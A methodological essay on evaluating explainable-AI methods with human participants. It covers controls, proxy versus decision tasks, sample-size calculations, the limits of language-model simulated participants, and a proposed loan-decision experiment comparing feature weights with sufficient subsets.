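An experiment that compares only weights and subsets will usually rate one above the other, even if both are useless. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a review of 97 user studies, therefore recommends including a group that sees no explanations. Of the studies that compared trust with and without explanations, about half found that explanations increased it and about half couldn't confirm an increase. The review also suggests random explanations as a control, to show whether people respond to the content or just to having something to read.

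A fair comparison also benefits from including an explanation that ought to work, such as Im and colleagues' "oracle". If even that doesn't significantly improve accuracy, as in their study, the experiment might not be able to detect the benefit of a good explanation, so the failure of the real ones is only weak evidence against them.

Another group should see both kinds of explanation, since Camburu and colleagues suggested that people might infer more from the two together. The closest test so far is Hase and Bansal's combined condition, which merged LIME and Anchors with two other methods. On the income data, it was rated second-highest, at 5.10 out of 7, but raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. The margin of error was about ten points, so this doesn't rule out a real benefit. Four explanations at once may also have been too much to take in, so a subset shown with a short list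 of weights would be a fairer test.

### Proxy tasks and real decisions

Predicting a model's output is a proxy task. People rarely need to do it at work, but researchers hope it shows how useful an explanation would be for real decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* by using nearly the same explanations in proxy tasks and decision-making tasks.

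Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted whether a simulated AI would say that fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. In the decision task, 102 other people made that judgement themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time. It explained half of its answers with four photographs of similar meals and the other half with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

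| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Decision task: preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred the similar meals in the proxy task but the ingredients in the decision task, even though the similar meals made them better at noticing the AI's mistakes. Accuracy in the proxy task was the same for both explanations, so it didn't show that one was better for noticing mistakes.

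Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the proxy task forces people to study the explanations, while people making a decision can ignore them. A third experiment offers some support. Eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task.

The two main tasks also differed in other ways. In the proxy task, people already knew the true fat content, and the explanations didn't reveal the AI's answer. The reversal may therefore not be entirely due to attention. It is unlikely to be chance, though, because Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with the same main results.

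Prediction tests can still show whether people can learn how a model behaves, which an auditor needs to know. But a bank that wants better lending decisions has to measure those decisions. Any study should also record preference separately from performance, preferably after the performance test, so that asking people which explanation they prefer doesn't influence how they use the explanations.

### Who takes part

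Each person sees one kind of explanation in a between-subject experiment and all of them in a within-subject experiment. About 55% of the 97 user studies were between-subject, 30% were within-subject and 15% mixed the two.

Within-subject experiments need far fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison. But someone who has learned from a list of weights that debts matter will still know it when they see the subsets. Varying the order only partly solves this, since people may carry over more from weights to subsets than from subsets to weights. Rawshan and colleagues chose a between-subject design in *CoAX* for this reason. It is probably best to measure performance between subjects and preference within subjects, because people can't compare explanations they haven't seen.

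Researchers should also screen participants before assigning them to groups. If they instead remove people who misunderstand their assigned explanation, they will remove more of the weaker participants from the group shown the more confusing format, which will make that format look better than it is.

Most studies recruit people who aren't experts. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), crowd workers can provide large amounts of data but often want to finish quickly to get paid. Professionals are harder to find. The survey, which reviews 97 studies, mentions experiments with fourteen medical professionals and five radiologists. Samples of that size can reveal problems with a display but are too small to detect modest differences in accuracy.

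Crowd workers are good enough for testing whether people can read an explanation and predict a simple model's output from it. They are less suitable for testing reliance on a model's advice, since a loan officer knows things about borrowers that crowd workers don't, which might lead her to reject bad advice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of effects that appear with students in a laboratory but not with professionals at work. Researchers could compare many formats on crowd workers and then test the best few on professionals.

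### How many people

On Hase and Bansal's income data, people were right about 82% of the time with LIME and 76% with Anchors. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If every response were independent, the number of responses per group would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With p₁ = 0.82 and p₂ = 0.76, this gives

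n = 7.84 × (0.1476 + 0.1824) / 0.0036 ≈ 719.

Responses from the same person aren't independent, because someone who understands the explanation will tend to get many answers right. If each person gives m responses and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number of responses grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 32 responses and a correlation of 0.1, the calculation is:

1. The factor is 1 + 31 × 0.1 = 4.1.
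2. Each group needs 719 × 4.1 ≈ 2,948 responses.
3. At 32 responses per person, that is about 92 people per group.

Hase and Bansal had 39 tests for ten combinations of method and dataset, or about four per combination. They got more information from each person by measuring accuracy before and after the explanations, but with so few tests, their wide intervals aren't surprising.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption that can be checked against the results of *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* People given fully correct explanations averaged 69% on 20 test questions. If their responses had been independent, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 10 points. The actual standard deviation was 23.7 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.22. The correlation was about 0.09 with 85% correct explanations and 0.02 with 70% correct ones. It was highest with fully correct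 explanations because some people learned to use them and others stayed near chance. The next table shows how many people each group would need.

| Correlation | 16 responses each | 32 responses each | 64 responses each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 58 | 36 | 25 |
| 0.10 | 112 | 92 | 82 |
| 0.22 | 193 | 176 | 167 |

Extra questions help little once the correlation reaches 0.1, because each group still needs at least 719 × 0.1, or about 72, people however many questions each person answers. If an explanation works very well for some people and not at all for others, even 92 may be too few. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* had about 50 people per group, and its results didn't show whether the 6.6-point difference between its two best explanations was real.

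In a within-subject experiment, each person would answer 16 questions with weights and 16 with subsets. About 40 people in total would be enough, instead of 184, if individual ability affected both scores equally and what people learned from one format didn't carry over to the other.

Ignoring the correlation can make a chance difference look statistically significant. In Buçinca and colleagues' decision task, people with explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people with only the AI's advice (p = .02). The degrees of freedom show that the test treated 2,016 responses from 84 people as independent. With 24 responses per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.3, and the p-value rises to about .2. The difference between the two explanations when the AI was wrong doesn't have this problem, because that test compared each person with themselves.

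Few studies are large enough to detect a six-point difference. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) found a median of 98 participants across all groups in between-subject studies, and 40 in within-subject studies. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested seven kinds of explanation and a control on 286 people, or about 36 per group. Xuan and colleagues calculated that they needed 53 people per condition for their credit-card experiment, but that was to detect a "medium" effect, which is somewhat larger than six points would be here. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) had 38 people and acknowledges that this was too few to detect medium effects.

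### Simulated participants

Language models could provide thousands of responses at little cost. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave 14 models adapted versions of five explanation studies and compared the models' rankings with people's. The average correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the five studies ranked only three conditions, and a random order of three items has a correlation of 0.5 or more half the time. In one of these studies, people scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% in the three conditions, so the order of their scores may have been partly chance. Kenny and colleagues say rankings are most reliable when the explanations are very different and the effects on people are large, but weights and subsets may well differ by only a few points.

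Simulated participants can also show differences where people show none. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe a study that used language models to simulate 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in people. A simulation might easily suggest that format matters to human readers when it doesn't.

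Language models may predict a classifier's outputs without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, language models given only a task description and the class names predicted more than 70% of a classifier's outputs on several datasets, even though the classifier was wrong half the time. When the researchers replaced the class names with neutral labels, the best explanation only revealed which label stood for which class and contained no information about how the classifier worked.

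Hullman and colleagues consider simulations suitable for exploring ideas but not enough on their own to confirm a hypothesis. They also describe methods that combine many simulated responses with a smaller human sample and use the human data to correct the bias. These methods can make estimates more precise, but only to the extent that the simulated responses predict the human ones.

Simulations are useful for improving an experiment before people take part. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) has 50 simulated participants answer a draft questionnaire, then examines their reasoning for signs that they misread a question. Chen and colleagues propose using their trained programs to discard explanations that lack the necessary information.

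### How often studies meet these requirements

Most research on explanations doesn't test them on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) could identify a human evaluation in only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%. They searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user experiment", so they must have missed studies that used other wording. Nauta and colleagues had earlier surveyed 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five tested their methods on users. The true share is probably well above 0.7%, but still a small minority. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) reviewed eleven surveys and also found that researchers rely heavily on measures that don't involve people.

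Many of the human evaluations are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Suh and colleagues found that in many of them, researchers asked participants little more than whether they thought a method was explainable, or compared the method with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* reports that user studies often leave out participants' characteristics or don't specify the measures used.

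The direct comparisons of weights and rules are better than this, but each has a weakness. Delaunay varied content and display independently and included a control group, but used a test that favoured short lists. Hase and Bansal had good controls for prediction, but few participants and a different display for each method. Cau and Spano studied decisions and included a group that saw only the model's advice, but they showed weights as a chart and anchors as a table.

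### A proposed experiment

Researchers could meet most of the requirements in one experiment on a loan model with eight yes-or-no features and known rules. It would have eight groups of 92 people, or 736 in total:

| Content | Text | Graphic |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | sentences that give each weight and its sign | bars on a fixed scale |
| Subset | "These entries are enough for a refusal, whatever the others are" | application form with those entries outlined |
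| Both | the two texts together | outlined form with bars beside it |
| None | application as text | application as a form |

Half of the people in each weights group would see all eight weights. The other half would see only as many weights as the subset has features, plus the sum of the rest. The subset would be the smallest one that is sufficient in the strict sense, with ties broken at random. The researchers would publish these choices, the scoring and the planned analysis before recruiting anyone.

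1. Everyone passes a test of the general instructions and is then randomly assigned to a group.
2. They study 16 applications with the model's decisions and their group's explanations.
3. They predict the decisions for 32 new applications without explanations. The model is wrong about repayment in half of these cases, and each person gets a different random selection of applications.
4. After each prediction, they choose whether to stake points on it. A correct stake earns one point and a wrong one loses three. Everyone has to answer, but the stakes still show whether they know when to trust their answer.
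5. They see further applications with explanations and predict what would happen if one entry changed.
6. Finally, they see all four kinds of content for the same application and choose the one they would want.

The fifth step needs separate scores for changes inside and outside the subset. Changing an entry outside the subset can't change the decision, and a careful reader of the subset will know this. When the changed entry is inside, the subset doesn't show whether the decision will change, but the weights at least allow an estimate. Half of the changes inside the subset should reverse the decision, so that people can't succeed by always giving the same answer.

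*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* paid participants £3 for 20 minutes. At that rate, a 40-minute session would cost about £4,400 for all participants, before fees. With a correlation of 0.1, the experiment could detect a six-point difference between weights and subsets within either display, or a difference of just over four points with the displays combined. It could detect a change in that difference between displays only if the change were at least about 8.5 points. A pilot study should estimate the correlation first, because a correlation of 0.22 would nearly double the number of participants needed.

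A second sample should make loan decisions with the model's advice and the same eight displays. Participants would also see one relevant fact that the model doesn't have, such as an applicant's recent job loss, to give them some basis for rejecting bad advice. Loan officers could then repeat this part with the best one or two formats.

The main results would support different views:

- If people predict new cases better with weights than with subsets in both displays, and better than with no explanation, weights should be the default for people who need to predict a model. The opposite result would favour subsets.
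- If accuracy is similar but people earn more points from their stakes with subsets, this would support Ribeiro and colleagues' claim that rules make it easier to see where an explanation applies.
- If people with both explanations do clearly better than people with either one, Camburu and colleagues are right that the two complement each other. It would also support them, though less strongly, if subsets win when the change lies outside the subset and weights win when it lies inside.
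- If weights win as a graphic and subsets win as text, there is no general answer about content, and designers should choose the two together.
- If most people choose the format that gives the lower scores, preference is a poor basis for choosing an explanation, at least for this task.
- If no explanation beats the group without one, the margin of error determines what follows. With both displays combined, it would be about three points either way, so an estimate near zero would rule out a six-point benefit. The decision task could still show a benefit, but otherwise the bank would have little reason to show its officers either explanation.
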